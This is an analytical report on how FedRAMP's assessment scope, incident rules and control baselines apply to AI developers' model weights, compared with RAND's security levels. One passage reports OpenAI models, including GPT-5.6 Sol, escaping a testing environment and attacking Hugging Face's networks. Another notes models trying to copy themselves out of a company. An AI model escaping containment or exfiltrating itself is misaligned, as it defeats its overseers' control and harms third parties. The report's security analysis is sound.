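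The line is less clear if a developer trains a model further on an agency's records, since the new weights might reveal some of their contents. FedRAMP partly dealt with this case when it began giving priority to certain AI services, requiring them to guarantee that "any model information from training on customer data" would stay in the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise (FedRAMP, 2025). This protects some weights, but its purpose is to keep the customer's secrets rather than the developer's.

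The provider determines and maintains "all aspects" of the offering, within FedRAMP's rules, and documents them in its certification package. It must also explain how information flows through the service. FedRAMP's reviewers spent years trying to learn this about GCC High. The assessor and FedRAMP can question what the provider submits, but both start from the provider's account of its own company.

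FedRAMP wants the scope to be narrow. It says the rules help providers avoid "unnecessary review of components that do not affect the offering's security". This makes sense for a program that exists to serve agencies. A benefits agency gains little from an audit of a research laboratory that will never handle a claimant's file, and it might pay for the audit through higher prices.

The rule sets a minimum, so a developer could include more systems than it has to. But each extra system adds work and gives an assessor another place to find problems. A developer can also describe other systems in a clearly marked, separate supplement to its package. Describing excellent security on its research computers there would give agencies useful information, but FedRAMP does not certify anything in the supplement.

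The rule applies to Classes B, C and D. For 20x, the newer certification type, it has been mandatory for new certifications since 4 July 2026 and will be mandatory for existing ones from 1 January 2027. For Rev5, the older type, it is optional until 1 January 2027, when it becomes mandatory for new and existing certifications. Companies that already hold a certification have a grace period that ends with their first independent assessment started after that date. Because these assessments are typically annual, some services could keep an older scope for much of 2027.

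The older term for the scope was the "authorization boundary". FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (April 2025) proposed dropping it, partly because an agency's ATO has its own boundary, which always includes parts of the agency's environment as well as the cloud service. The proposal already contained the two tests, but applied them to "federal information", a broader term that includes information created for the government. Under that wording, someone might have argued that a model trained specially for an agency was federal information. The change to "federal customer data" makes that argument harder.

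### Applying the tests to an AI developer

The table below applies both tests to a typical developer. The answers are inferences from the rule's wording, not FedRAMP findings, and a provider or assessor could reasonably disagree with some of them. "Arguable" means the answer depends on how the developer has set up its systems or on how one reads "likely".

| Part of the company | In scope? | Reason (inferred) |
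|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights that serves agencies | In | The model uses these weights to process agency data, and altered weights could corrupt the results |
| Copy that serves only commercial customers | Arguable | Out if it runs on separate machines under separate administrators; in if agency requests can reach the same machines |
| Training clusters | Arguable | They hold no agency data if the developer does not train on it, but a flaw planted during training could carry over into the served model |
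| Stored checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Out | They neither handle agency data nor affect it, except for any copy from which the developer loads the agencies' model |
| Unreleased models | Out | No agency uses them yet |
| Researchers' machines | Out | They have no agency data, unless a researcher can use one to reach the service or change what it runs |
| Company-wide sign-on | In | If the service's administrators log in through it, whoever controls it could reach agency data |
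| Pipeline that builds and ships models | In | Whoever controls its last steps can replace the model that agencies use; the earlier steps are arguable |
| Outside data centers | Arguable | In some form, those that run the service are in; those that only train models raise the same question as the developer's own clusters |

An earlier draft of FedRAMP's boundary guidance supports the answers on sign-on and the pipeline. It placed authentication systems, management and orchestration tools, and cryptographic keys inside the boundary, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP releases new draft authorization boundary guidance*. FedRAMP has since replaced that guidance, so it is not binding, but the reasoning still fits the second test. An attacker who takes over the sign-on system can log in as the chatbot's administrator without finding a weakness in the chatbot itself.

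Large developers rent much of their computing from outside data centers. Under the April 2025 proposal, if a rented service already had FedRAMP authorization, only the developer's configuration and use of it would be in scope, because someone had already assessed the rest. If the service had no authorization, every aspect of it that met either test would be in scope. The current rule calls for the provider to document how it uses each relevant third-party resource, why it needs it, and how it limits the risk to federal customer data. Since 2 November 2026, FedRAMP has listed these resources on its Marketplace pages and marked which are certified, so outsiders can check part of this themselves.

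Training clusters are the hardest part to classify. Someone who wanted them in scope could argue that training determines how the model handles an agency's data. If an intruder tampered with training so that the finished model mishandled certain claims, the benefits agency would get wrong letters even if the servers running the model were secure. On this view, the training cluster is "likely to impact" the integrity of agency data.

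The counterargument is that "likely" refers to the chance that the resource will affect agency data, not to how much harm sabotage would do. A developer that tests its models carefully before releasing them might fairly say that sabotage is improbable and that the tests would probably catch it. The narrower reading also fits FedRAMP's stated wish to avoid unnecessary review. Without some such limit, the scope would extend to every company that supplied the developer with training data or chips. A provider could probably defend leaving out its training clusters, and because the provider draws the scope, the assessor starts from the provider's reading.

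The table omits weights that a developer delivers for an agency to install on its own servers. FedRAMP excludes such software if the provider does not help operate it. Only the agency's own ATO would cover that copy of the weights.

### Tampering counts, copying mostly does not

The second test gives very different results for an intruder who changes the served weights and one who copies them. If an intruder alters the weights behind the benefits agency's chatbot so that it wrongly tells some claimants they missed a deadline, the agency may send false letters and put false information in its files. If the intruder deletes the weights, the agency cannot use the chatbot until the developer restores them. But if the intruder only copies the weights, the chatbot gives the same answers as before, nobody has read or changed a claimant's records, and the agency may never notice.

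Tampering seems to fall within the rule, even if federal customer data is read strictly as what the agency supplies. A false letter drafted by the model leaves the agency's original record intact, but staff will store the draft in the service and send it back for revision, at which point the agency has supplied it. A corrupted model could also damage that data more directly, for example by editing an uploaded spreadsheet incorrectly. An assessor who ignored tampering because the first false sentence came from the provider would be missing the purpose of the rule.

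The difference affects how a developer controls access. Suppose the developer keeps a master copy of its weights in a storage system that holds no agency data, and the agencies' servers load the model from there. Three hundred researchers can read the file, but only an automated release process can change it. This arrangement is fairly good for the agency, because none of the researchers can tamper with the model, but it is terrible protection against theft, because any of them can steal a copy. An assessor might still object to so many people having access, since general access rules apply to everything in scope, but would struggle to describe any harm to federal customer data.

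Copying the weights could also contribute to a loss of agency data later. A thief with a copy could experiment freely to find wording that tricks the model into revealing confidential text, then hide that wording in a document that agency staff will probably upload. I doubt this is probable enough to count as "likely" in most cases. If it were, every copy of the weights would be in scope wherever the developer kept it, including the checkpoints and the training clusters, and the rule would no longer keep assessments narrow.

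The served copy of the weights is often on the same machines as agency data, so most thieves would find it hard to steal that copy without endangering the data. Protecting the data therefore partly protects the weights. But if identical weights are also on a research cluster outside the scope, a thief can steal them from there and ignore the well-guarded servers.

### Would a developer have to report stolen weights?

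Under federal law, an "incident" includes any event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the confidentiality of information or an information system. Weights are information, so stealing them is an incident. But a "FedRAMP reportable incident" must involve actual or likely harm to the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, so stealing weights from a research computer that holds no agency data does not count.

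FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) requires the provider to decide promptly whether an incident is reportable. If it is not, FedRAMP's process is complete.

A theft of model weights alone can happen within the assessment scope without having to be reported to FedRAMP. Suppose an employee copies the master file from the storage system described above. The system is in scope because tampering with it could affect agencies, but the theft is not reportable because the employee changed nothing and saw no agency data.

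When a qualifying incident has one of the three most serious ratings, a Class C provider has one hour to send an initial report, and a Class D provider has 15 minutes. The provider rates an incident by its effect on agencies, from one that only some users would notice to a debilitating effect on more than one agency. If the provider does not promptly estimate a rating, it must use the highest. The initial report must describe the incident, the effect on federal customers and the agencies that are probably affected. It does not require a separate entry for what the provider lost, though an honest description of the incident would presumably mention stolen weights. The reports go to FedRAMP, agency customers and others with a direct interest in the service, not to the general public.

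The earlier rules were broader, requiring providers to report even a "potential" loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*, written while the change was still a proposal, called the new test "significantly narrower". A theft from a certified service might therefore have been reportable under the older procedure but not under the new one. Some providers may still follow the older procedure, because the grace period for existing Rev5 certifications runs until 1 June 2027.

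The change makes sense because agencies that receive a report about every suspicious event will stop reading the reports, and a provider can only realistically meet a one-hour deadline if it can tell quickly whether the deadline applies. An agency can also require more in its contract than FedRAMP does. But a lack of reported incidents under the new rules would be poor evidence that a developer had never lost its weights.

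### OpenAI's authorization

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a "FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization" for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organizations, and its API Platform, which lets customers' software send requests to OpenAI's models. The company said that agencies' use would be subject to their own policies and authorization decisions, and that agencies could examine the Minimum Assessment Scope and the supporting evidence in its online portal.

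The authorization came from a pilot program. The pilot for the Moderate level ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). It was open to AI services FedRAMP had prioritized, companies that had passed an earlier pilot, and a few kinds of critical service. FedRAMP was pleased with the results, but noted that assessors had "faced a lack of clarity regarding the necessary depth and coverage of testing". This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about certifications from this period, even for the systems the assessors examined.

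OpenAI's Marketplace entry now reads "20x Pilot" and "Class C (Moderate)", and FedRAMP counts one agency authorization for it. The entry gives 9 January 2026 as the certification date, but FedRAMP did not grant its first Moderate pilot authorizations until 6 March. The January date probably belongs to an earlier certification at the Low level, which OpenAI had planned to complete by November 2025.

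OpenAI describes the certified products as versions of its commercial products with additional access restrictions and fewer features, in a customer help page titled *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. Agencies' software must send all its requests to a separate government address. An organization that already uses ChatGPT Enterprise cannot convert its workspace and has to move its users to a new one.

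The missing features show how precisely a provider can define the scope. The help page lists six supported API methods. In a web browser, agencies get the ordinary chat mode but not yet the "Work" mode. Web search uses pages that OpenAI has indexed and stored, so results may be out of date. Programmers can use OpenAI's command-line coding tool, but only one exact version, with a configuration file they must not modify. The desktop app is in limited rollout.

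OpenAI does not give a reason for each omission. It may have left out live web search because a search based on an agency's confidential document could send some of the document's contents to other websites. An agency cannot assume that the certification covers a feature just because the commercial version of the same product has it. There is even less reason to assume that the certification covers OpenAI's research computers, which are not part of the product.

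A separate address for requests shows that OpenAI handles agencies' requests differently, which helps keep their data apart from other customers' data, but it does not prove that the model runs on separate machines. Whether the weights behind that address are better protected than OpenAI's other copies depends on where OpenAI stores them and who can read them. OpenAI also promises not to train on agencies' data, which is good for agencies but removes the most obvious reason to include its training clusters in the assessment.

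### How GPT-5.6 arrived

The most capable model OpenAI named in its April announcement was GPT-5.5. On 9 July 2026, it released the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to the public. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* reports that federal customers got them one day later, according to an OpenAI spokesperson. OpenAI added the new models under its existing authorization. By late July, several of them were available to all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services, according to a source familiar with the matter.

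FedRAMP's rules provide for this. The *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes to a certified service by the risk they bring. An "adaptive" change is a normal improvement without substantial new risk, and one of the examples given is adding models to an approved AI service, as long as this does not expose federal customer data to new services. The provider makes the change first and then has ten business days to tell its customers and FedRAMP. The notice must include an analysis of the impact and a summary of any new risks.

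A "transformative" change requires much more notice. The provider must announce its initial plans at least 30 business days in advance and its final plans at least ten. FedRAMP's examples include moving large amounts of agency data to another data center and starting to train on federal customer data. If the current rules had treated GPT-5.6 as transformative, OpenAI would have had to notify its government customers in late May, about a month before it showed the models to its first selected partners.

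| | Adding a model to an approved AI service | Starting to train on agency data |
|---|---|---|
| Type of change | Adaptive | Transformative |
| Notice before the change | None | At least 30 business days for initial plans, then at least 10 for final plans |
| Notice after the change | Within 10 business days | Within 5 business days, and again after the provider verifies the change |

FedRAMP used to require providers to ask the government for permission to make significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes this requirement as one of the largest historical incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services. As a result, agencies often had to wait for improvements. The new approach is reasonable if the concern is agency data, because a new model on the same servers, behind the same logins and under the same promises about data,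 probably has little effect on what happens to that data.

A new model could change a lot for weight security. A more capable model is a more attractive target, and its theft could do more damage. A developer might reasonably want to move its best model to a more secure facility, or cut the number of people who can read the weights. FedRAMP's examples don't include a model's value to a thief as a reason for a new assessment. FedRAMP certifications apply to the cloud service offering listed on the Marketplace, as the source who spoke to Nextgov/FCW correctly said, and the models inside that offering can change.

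GPT-5.6 also shows how the same weights can move into the assessment scope. OpenAI must have finished training the models by late June, when selected partners began to test them. At that time no federal customer was using them through the certified service, so on the reading above the weights were out of scope. On 10 July OpenAI began to serve agencies with them, and the copy that did so was in. The weights might have been equally valuable to a thief on both dates. Any thief who had taken them in June would have had an early copy of a model that agencies were about to use, without touching anything that FedRAMP had certified. (California, by contrast, has a law that specifically addresses the security of unreleased weights.)

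OpenAI's testing caused a serious incident of another kind when a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, got out of a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A testing environment with no agency data and no influence on the service would be outside the assessment scope, so OpenAI's certification was no evidence of how well the company could contain a model there. At a conference on 23 July, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, called for developers to devote serious security resources to developing and testing models, and said of companies with the wrong approach, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". However, FedRAMP's scope rule leaves much of that development and testing unexamined.

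### Other developers in the Marketplace

According to FedRAMP, the Marketplace listed 557 certified services in November 2026, 37 of them under 20x. Like OpenAI, Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine, has a direct listing. FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* lists two of its business products, which had a Class B certification under 20x in May. In November, Perplexity became the first company to receive Class C through the full 20x process rather than the pilot, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). The Marketplace's recent additions also included Cursor, an AI coding tool.

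As with OpenAI, each of these listings is for a product. A buyer interested in weight security would first have to ask whether the company trains its own models. If a certified product relies on another developer's model, the buyer may learn something from the certification about how requests reach that model, but very little about the laboratory that trained it.

In April 2025, Palantir, a software company with many government customers, announced that Anthropic would take a different route by using Palantir's FedStart program. FedStart lets other companies run their products inside Palantir's accredited environment. FedScoop reported at the time that Anthropic had previously shown interest in an authorization of its own. The FedRAMP Marketplace lists *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* with a Class D certification under Rev5. Amazon and Google also sell access to Anthropic's Claude models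 through their own certified clouds.

In its answers to questions from public-sector customers, Anthropic says that Claude for Government is authorized at FedRAMP High and that Claude Enterprise, its commercial product for large organizations, is not FedRAMP authorized. Anthropic updates Claude for Government with its latest commercial models, so two customers can use the same model, one through an authorized product and the other through an unauthorized one. Anthropic says the models themselves are not FedRAMP authorized because "AI models are software components, not cloud services."

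## Which attackers are the controls built for?

The assessment covers some copies of a developer's weights, most clearly the copy used to answer agencies' questions. Most of the security measures around that copy come from a control baseline. The impact level determines the baseline, so choosing one doesn't require naming the attacker that the system should withstand. A buyer therefore can't tell from "FedRAMP High" whether a service could keep out a foreign intelligence service or only a criminal who makes little effort.

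### From impact level to baseline

NIST publishes the measures in SP 800-53, a catalog of more than a thousand controls and control enhancements, now in its fifth revision (Rev. 5). For example, SC-7, the seventh control in the family on system and communications protection, requires an organization to monitor and control traffic at the system's borders. An enhancement of that control, SC-7(10), requires the organization to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of information, and to run exfiltration tests.

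NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sets one security baseline for each impact level and a separate privacy baseline that applies at every level. An agency can tailor its baseline by removing controls that don't apply, adding others and filling in the blanks that many controls contain. SC-7(21), for instance, requires an organization to isolate certain system components but lets it decide which ones.

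FedRAMP has its own, longer versions of the baselines for cloud services. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* gives these totals, which include enhancements:

| FedRAMP Rev. 5 baseline | Controls | Current label |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 156 | Class B |
| Moderate | 323 | Class C |
| High | 410 | Class D |

The totals date from 2023, and current ones may differ slightly because FedRAMP now uses version 5.2.0 of the catalog, according to its *Rev5 Control Guidance*. NIST's own high baseline has 370 controls, by the count in myctrl.tools' online copy of the catalog, *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. FedRAMP is also stricter in places at the moderate level. NIST expects organizations to apply AC-2(12), which covers monitoring accounts for unusual use, only in high-impact systems, but FedRAMP's *Access Control* lists it for both Class C and Class D.

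The number of controls in a baseline is a poor measure of its strength. When FedRAMP moved to Rev. 5, its moderate baseline lost two controls, mainly because NIST had merged several into others, according to Schellman, a firm that performs FedRAMP assessments. Most of the protections remained in the baseline under other controls.

Schellman reports that FedRAMP took attackers into account when it drew up these lists, scoring each control on how well it prevents, detects or responds to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of what real intruders do. Such scores are a sensible way to choose among controls, but they don't establish which attackers the whole list would stop, because an amateur and an intelligence agency can use the same technique with very different skill and patience.

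Two systems with the same impact level can also face very different attackers. Suppose one agency runs a system that sets medicine doses in a hospital, and another keeps a database of protected witnesses' addresses. A failure of either could kill someone, so both agencies start from the high baseline. The hospital mostly has to worry about extortion gangs, who will usually move on if an easier victim is available, whereas someone who wants to find a particular witness will keep trying. A careful agency would notice this in its risk assessment and add controls, but the choice of baseline would not prompt it to.

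In the 2013 edition of its control catalog, NIST listed insider threats and advanced persistent threats among the situations that its baselines did not specifically address. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded attacker who pursues the same target for a long time. The current baselines do somewhat more about insiders. All three require training on how to recognize an insider threat (AT-2(2)), according to myctrl.tools. Training on advanced persistent threats (AT-2(5)) is in the catalog but in none of the baselines.

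### What Key Security Indicators change

Under Rev5, FedRAMP's older certification type, a provider explains in writing how its service implements each control, and an assessor checks whether the explanations are true. Because there are hundreds of controls, the document is very long and can be out of date soon after the provider finishes it.

The newer type, 20x, largely replaces these narratives with Key Security Indicators. An indicator is a short statement of a result the service should achieve, such as users logging in with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. The provider shows that it achieves the result, with automated checks where possible, and keeps checking after certification. For example, it might supply a daily count of accounts that lack a security key instead of a paragraph about its login policy.

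For many purposes, these indicators are better evidence than a narrative. A narrative can describe a policy that staff have stopped following, while a daily count will probably reveal the lapse. The indicators give better proof that a measure works, but they don't establish which attackers it should stop. A provider could show that every administrator logs in with a security key and still know very little about whether one of them is planning to steal the weights.

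### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, starts from the attackers. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and ability, listed 38 routes to a developer's weights, and asked the experts how feasible each route was for each group. They generally placed a protection at the level of the least capable attackers who could use the route it blocks.

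The result was a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists who make a moderate effort | Individual professionals, and capable groups on a low-priority job |
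| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in most of their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in most of their top-priority operations | The few operations that the most powerful states care about most |

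SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the weights are for a state. RAND describes SL4 attackers as able to carry out operations at that level more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the few operations that get a state's best people and tools. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures its experts thought a system would need. Each benchmark includes everything from the levels below. The benchmarks cover training, research, a developer's internal use of its models, public services and copies on a customer's premises, some of which FedRAMP's scope rule can leave out.

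Some of RAND's measures look unusual next to a federal baseline. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights, and it calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. It also calls for two independent layers of security, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely, rising to four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5.

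The higher levels are less certain than they appear in the table. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on defense against states ranged from believing the SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND also wrote that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime. So a developer that says it has reached SL3 is normally reporting its own judgment or that of someone it hired.

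RAND deals only with theft and leaves tampering aside, which is almost the reverse of the emphasis in FedRAMP's scope rule.

### How developers and researchers have used the scale

By March 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and all but Naver, a South Korean internet company, had included a section on weight security, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, found that the frameworks commonly call for protection against more sophisticated thieves as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. RAND had designed its levels to fit this kind of policy, and Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommends a particular RAND level for each of several dangerous capabilities.

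RAND has since extended the scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These also have five levels, aligned with the same five groups of attackers. Insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A developer could protect its weights well and still lose the knowledge a rival would need to train a similar model.

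The most detailed revision so far concerns the top level, SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft's acknowledgments include security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, though this does not imply endorsement.

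RAND is concerned with theft, while Thiergart and colleagues also try to prevent tampering and outages. They count AI research, software and some model inputs and outputs among the assets to protect. They treat AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the company as a kind of insider threat, but leave measures specific to that problem for later versions.

The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. A developer that wants these in place by the time it finishes training a dangerous model has to start years earlier.

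### Eight protections compared

The following table compares FedRAMP's Rev. 5 high baseline, now used for Class D, with RAND's benchmarks. "Requires" means that a control in the baseline calls for the protection. "Allows" means that a provider could use the protection to meet a control but could also meet it in other ways. "Silent" means that no control specifically calls for the protection.

| Protection | Control in SP 800-53 | High baseline | RAND level |
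|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (people get only the access they need) | AC-6 | Requires | SL1 |
| Encryption at rest | SC-28(1) | Requires | SL1, with stronger encryption at SL2 |
| Staff screening | PS-3 | Requires | SL3 |
| Logging | AU-2 and AU-12 | Requires | SL1, with logs that nobody can edit at SL2 |
| Boundary protection | SC-7 | Requires | SL1 for a firewall, SL4 for isolated storage of weights |
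| Few central copies of weights | None; CM-12 is closest | Silent | SL3, with monitoring of copies at SL2 |
| Limits on outbound data volume | SC-7(10) | Allows | SL4, and an option for some access at SL3 |
| Protection of weights while in use | SC-49 is closest | Silent | SL4 |

The high baseline requires most of what RAND expects at the lower levels and is weakest on measures designed specifically for weights. This is roughly what one would expect from a general-purpose list of controls. Most government systems hold many small records that staff need to read, while a model's weights are a few huge files that almost nobody needs to read directly.

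Even where the baseline requires a protection, its strength can vary. PS-3 requires an organization to screen people before giving them access to a system, but lets the organization decide when to screen them again. For SL3, RAND recommends background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. For a higher security level, Thiergart and colleagues set a longer interval of 13 months for the most sensitive jobs, although they would also monitor these employees intensively.

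CM-12 (Information Location) requires an organization to identify and document where it keeps certain information and who has access to it. This could help a developer find forgotten copies of its weights if it chose to cover them. But a developer that documented copies on forty servers would still meet the control. RAND's SL3 benchmark would allow only a small number of centrally managed locations, and researchers could not make further copies for convenience.

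Limits on outbound data rely on the weights' large size. A leading model's weights can take up a terabyte or more, while a typical chatbot answer takes up a few thousand bytes. For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that physically cannot send out more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights in a year. At that rate, sending out a full copy would take 20 years. RAND advises a large safety margin because a thief might settle for a smaller or incomplete version. If a tenth of the data were enough, sending it out would take only two years.

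FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* lists SC-7(10), the control on exfiltration, for Class D only. NIST's suggestions for meeting it include monitoring for unusual traffic volumes and using software that detects sensitive data in outgoing traffic. A provider could install software that recognizes claimants' records without ever limiting traffic volume. Thiergart and colleagues use the same control to require a hardware limit. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Leaving them out of a general baseline is therefore not obviously a mistake.

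Weights are hard to protect while in use because a computer normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Confidential computing tries to solve this by decrypting them only inside a protected part of the hardware, where even the machine's administrator can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, although it was not ready for routine use in 2024. In their 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial AI chips, whose makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. The high baseline requires a system to keep running programs separate from one another (SC-39), but this would not necessarily stop an administrator from reading the weights. SC-49, which covers hardware-enforced separation, is in the catalog but not in the baseline.

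FedRAMP's baselines also omit the catalog's control PM-12, which requires a program to detect and respond to threats from insiders, whom RAND places at SL3. According to FedRAMP's *Rev 5 baselines have been approved and released* (2023), the baselines leave out controls in that family because they remain an agency's responsibility. An agency's program would monitor the agency's own employees. It would not normally monitor the insiders who matter most here, the engineers at an AI company who can read the weights.

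RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for controls equivalent to those of FedRAMP High, though not necessarily for certification, and a developer could cite this in its favor. But this is only one of about forty measures that RAND adds at SL4, on top of everything from SL1 to SL3, so FedRAMP High authorization alone does not show that a service has reached SL4.

### Can a developer apply the same controls to its weights?

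A defender of the federal approach could object that this comparison is unfair to SP 800-53, because a baseline is only a starting point. NIST lets private organizations use the catalog voluntarily and expects organizations to customize the baselines to protect their most important assets. A developer could decide that its weights are such an asset and specify the servers that hold them as the components to isolate under SC-7(21).

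The SL5 draft is good evidence for this objection, because Thiergart and colleagues wanted protection against the most capable states and found much of what they needed in the government's existing catalog, SP 800-53. They wrote most of the draft as an overlay on that catalog, which is a set of additions and adjustments for a particular kind of system. They chose the catalog because high-security organizations already use it and because an overlay makes it easy to see what is new. For example, they apply the dual authorization control, AC-3(2), to operations on the weights, so that no one can carry out those operations alone.

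The paper's requirements for secure buildings come from the rules for rooms where officials handle highly classified intelligence, and have no direct equivalent in SP 800-53. Other measures it requires are in the SP 800-53 catalog but not in FedRAMP's baselines, such as SC-8(5), which covers physically protected communication lines. The paper requires these lines for all traffic that leaves a secure area from systems that hold weights. It also expresses doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

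Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information generally follow NIST SP 800-171. SP 800-172 adds measures against more capable attackers, which it calls advanced persistent threats. One such measure is dual authorization for critical operations. RAND includes SP 800-171 in its SL3 benchmark, along with the top level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors, which draws on SP 800-172. These measures could do a lot to protect weights, but contractors are required to apply them only to government information, which doesn't usually include a commercial model's weights.

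NIST is also working on overlays for AI. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST (2025) argued that linking SP 800-53 to its guidance for AI developers would let developers build on practices they already have. It plans five overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST lists model weights among the components the overlays may address.

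Progress has been slow. In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast). On 20 October it renamed the project, because an executive order of 29 September requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as its latest document, with no public draft of any overlay. The overlay for developers could eventually be very useful for weight security, but it is not yet available for developers to follow or assessors to test against.

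The objection is therefore right about the catalog, but a FedRAMP certification is not evidence that a developer has used the catalog in this way. Suppose one developer has a FedRAMP High certification for its chatbot, with the usual controls set up to protect agencies' records, and keeps its newest model on a research cluster that no assessor has examined. Another developer has no certification but has applied the same 410 controls to its research cluster and named the weights in every relevant blank. The second developer could well protect its weights much better. To tell them apart, a buyer would have to ask which systems the controls cover and what each developer wrote in the blanks.

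## Have authorized vendors lost their own secrets?

Those two developers are hypothetical, but Microsoft and Google have been in much the same position as the first. Both lost control of confidential property while almost certainly holding FedRAMP authorizations for their cloud services. The property was source code and chip designs rather than model weights, but like weights, it belonged to the vendor, and someone could copy it without accessing an agency's records.

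Outsiders can learn what a vendor lost more easily than whether an assessor had examined the system that held it, because certification packages go to agencies, not the general public. These losses also came before the current scope rule took effect, when providers drew an "authorization boundary" instead. Any answer about scope is therefore an inference from what the companies, investigators and prosecutors disclosed.

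The vendors' status at the time also takes some inference. In May 2026, FedRAMP listed these totals on its Marketplace:

| Company | Cloud service | Agency authorizations | Reuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Azure Commercial Cloud | 87 | 580 |
| Microsoft | Azure Government | 68 | 470 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud | 95 | 420 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud High | 3 | 8 |
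| Google | Google Services (its cloud platform) | 27 | 414 |
| Google | Google Workspace | 18 | 606 |
| F5 | F5 Distributed Cloud | 0 | 0 |

The list has no dates, but Microsoft and Google are very unlikely to have built up hundreds of reuses in a year or two, so both were very probably authorized vendors when the losses occurred. Both were still on the list years later, so neither permanently lost its place in the program, though either could have been temporarily suspended or faced new conditions in between.

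### Microsoft's source code

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected an intruder in its corporate email. Microsoft (2024) attributed the attack to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-sponsored group. In March it reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. A rival or a spy can study source code for ideas or weaknesses.

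Microsoft wrote that the group had gained access to the repositories but did not say whether the group had copied any code. An intelligence service that can read a file can usually copy it, so it would be prudent to assume that the group did.

ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* reports that the group is believed to have got in through an old test account that was not part of Microsoft's live services, then reached corporate email and, from there, the code. By March, Microsoft had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems the company hosts for customers. The test account and the corporate email were therefore probably outside the scope of any FedRAMP assessment.

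It is harder to say whether the repositories fall within FedRAMP's scope, because a change to an email service's code could affect an agency's mail. Microsoft reported access to the code but did not mention any changes, so this is a real example of how FedRAMP's scope rule treats copying differently from tampering.

Microsoft's own systems were not perfectly separated from its customers', because some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. The company had to contact those customers so that they could protect themselves. Even when a cloud service is well protected, a customer can put a password at risk by emailing it to the vendor's staff.

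Microsoft does not seem to have lost any authorizations because of the intrusion. Its GCC High service, whose documentation had frustrated FedRAMP's reviewers, already had an ATO from the Justice Department. It received its FedRAMP authorization that December, eleven months after Microsoft disclosed the attack.

### Google's AI chip secrets

The Google case is more like a theft of model weights, because the thief worked at a leading AI developer and took information about how it trains its models. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarizes the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, software engineer Linwei Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded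 the material to his own computer.

The documents described the custom chips that Google uses to train and run large AI models, the software through which the chips communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding had meanwhile started an AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

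On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. In August, the trial judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The judge found enough evidence for the theft convictions and let them stand.

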